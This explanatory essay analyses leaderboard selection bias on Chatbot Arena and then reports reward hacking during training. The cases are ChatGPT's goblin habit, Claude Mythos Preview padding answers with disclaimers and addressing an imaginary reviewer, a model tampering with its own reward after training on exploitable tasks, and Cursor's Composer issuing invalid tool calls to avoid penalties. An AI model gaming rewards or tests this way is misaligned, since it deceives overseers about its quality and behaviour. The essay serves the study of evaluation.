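Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes a score for each AI model. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of their comparisons. The ranking influences press coverage and the AI industry, so companies have a strong reason to build models that its voters like.

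In November 2024, staff at the AI company Cohere asked the site's organisers why one of its models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals, and learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues then examined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found 27 unreleased versions from Meta on the site shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 if a separate leaderboard for models that handle images is included.

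Each company saw its results privately and could choose to publish only the best. To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores were within the expected statistical noise. This is correct, since the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a company that can pick the higher score benefits from that noise. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, as the margins in this test suggest, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 22 points too high on average.

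The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in its main text, but about 100 points from testing ten in a summary box. LMArena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the real bias was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure. With 3,000 votes per model, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high. For 20 versions to produce a gain of 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, which would have to come mostly from real differences in how much voters like each version.

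The advantage a model gains from luck shrinks as people vote on the released model. If the site keeps 2,000 votes from before the release and collects 2,000 more, this bias halves. But new votes don't remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. Suppose versions differ in quality and, independently, in a style that voters like, and each source of variation has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 27 versions will be about 28 points above average even with unlimited votes, and only half of that lead will come from quality. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models, but that argument applies only to the half that comes from quality.

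Companies can also tailor a model to these voters. In April 2025 the site listed a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the publicly released version of the model.

### Training on the arena's data

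Companies also learn from private tests what the site's users ask. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts help companies prepare for later ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They then compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

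| Training data from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains from arena data are specific to the arena, because accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not improve. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it would not measure a real improvement in written answers. LMArena objects to the use of ArenaHard because it relies on an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's, but a correlation across existing models might not hold for a model trained to do well on such prompts. The experiment therefore shows that arena data help with arena-like prompts, but not how much they would raise a model's score among real voters or whether its answers would be better outside the arena.

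Scores on the site can become misleading even if no company reacts to them. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that the site stopped showing in 2023 keeps a score based mostly on the earlier mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had nearly stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models whose strengths varied by task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

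### How the arena changed its rules

Singh and colleagues described the private testing as an undisclosed policy, whereas LMArena said it had published the policy in March 2024. LMSYS (2024), one of the groups that created the site, did allow companies to test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model, but its rules did not mention testing dozens of versions at once. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that any company could test several versions.

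By 30 April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* treated the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived. A company that wanted a score listed before a model's full release had to confirm in writing that the public would get the same model. The site also kept a public list of retired models.

These rules reduce the effect of luck and prevent confusion like that over Llama 4. However, companies may still test several versions and keep the results private, even under the later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and limiting each company to a few versions at a time, such as three. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and the site depends on companies to supply models.

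Companies introduced selection bias when they responded to the leaderboard by testing many versions and publishing the best. The score of a single version chosen in advance had no such bias. What voters like differed from what is good from the start, and tailoring models to voters made that difference affect the ranking more.

### A reward for playful language

Two disclosures from 2026 concern rewards that companies used to train their own models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which became noticeable after the release of GPT-5.1. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and a safety researcher who had noticed the two words asked colleagues to include them in the investigation.

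The main source of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as everywhere else. OpenAI had trained this personality with a separate reward signal, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes as a reward model. OpenAI compared the signal's scores for different answers to the same problem. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without.

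Comparing answers to the same problem rules out differences between tasks, which makes this evidence stronger than OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves, because an answer that mentions goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. Replacing only the creature words and scoring the answers again would show how much the words alone affect the score.

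The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, where mentions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. Developers had reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, which could pass the habit on to later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which used the words even more often than GPT-5.4. The company had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool.

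The signal probably overrated creature metaphors from the start, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the signal changed. Training turned this slight preference into a visible habit. Correcting the evaluator was not enough, because outputs it had already influenced remained in the data for the next model.

### An honesty reward and its caveats

Anthropic noticed a similar problem during training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly gamed a reward for honesty in February 2026 by adding too many disclaimers. It also addressed notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the training tasks. Wolf and colleagues also restarted the policy in their best simulated runs.

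Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured honesty or report how the scores changed. Most likely, caveats were a reasonable sign of honesty while the model used them mainly when it was unsure, but stopped being one when it added them everywhere. If so, the policy's reaction made the evaluator inaccurate, as padding did with the length grader.

Such checks are hard to sustain. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could inspect them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems that included exploitable rewards and broken tasks. It restored the flagged tasks only after they were repaired. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept faulty tasks in training longer.

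Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real tasks whose rewards it knew to be exploitable, then tested the model in simulated situations. The model attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with its own reward, and it misbehaved more than the version from before this training. This is good evidence that exploitable rewards can affect behaviour beyond the tasks that contain them, but it doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary training run, in which most tasks are sound. Simulations are also harder to interpret when models show signs of knowing that they are being evaluated. In one simulation, Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about generalising from the result.

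### Training on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two ways the model avoided penalties. They don't say whether a learned evaluator converts users' behaviour into rewards, but the policy's reaction affected the data much as it would in iterated RLHF.

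Cursor's coding model, Composer, edits files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to issue invalid ones on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 point and failure earns −1. With a 30% chance of success, a real attempt earns −0.4 points on average, while a discarded example earns nothing. Under this scoring, an invalid call is better whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

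The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. Both rules were faulty from the start, but the faults mattered only once the policy learned to exploit them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to get away with gaming a reward when real people are trying to get work done. That is plausible for code, since users will notice if a program doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which the users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like. In Cursor's trials, users kept 2.28% more of the new model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These trials had a comparison group, but they measured reactions similar to those Cursor rewards, so they could miss faults that users don't notice.

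*The Verification Horizon* (2026) draws on the Qwen developers' work on coding agents to conclude that no fixed reward can remain effective as a policy becomes more capable, and it recommends improving the evaluator alongside the policy. That advice fits flattery and excess caveats, because a policy can find new ways to please users or appear honest after developers correct the old ones. But Cursor's rule for invalid tool calls needed only one correction, and a more capable policy would gain nothing by making such calls.
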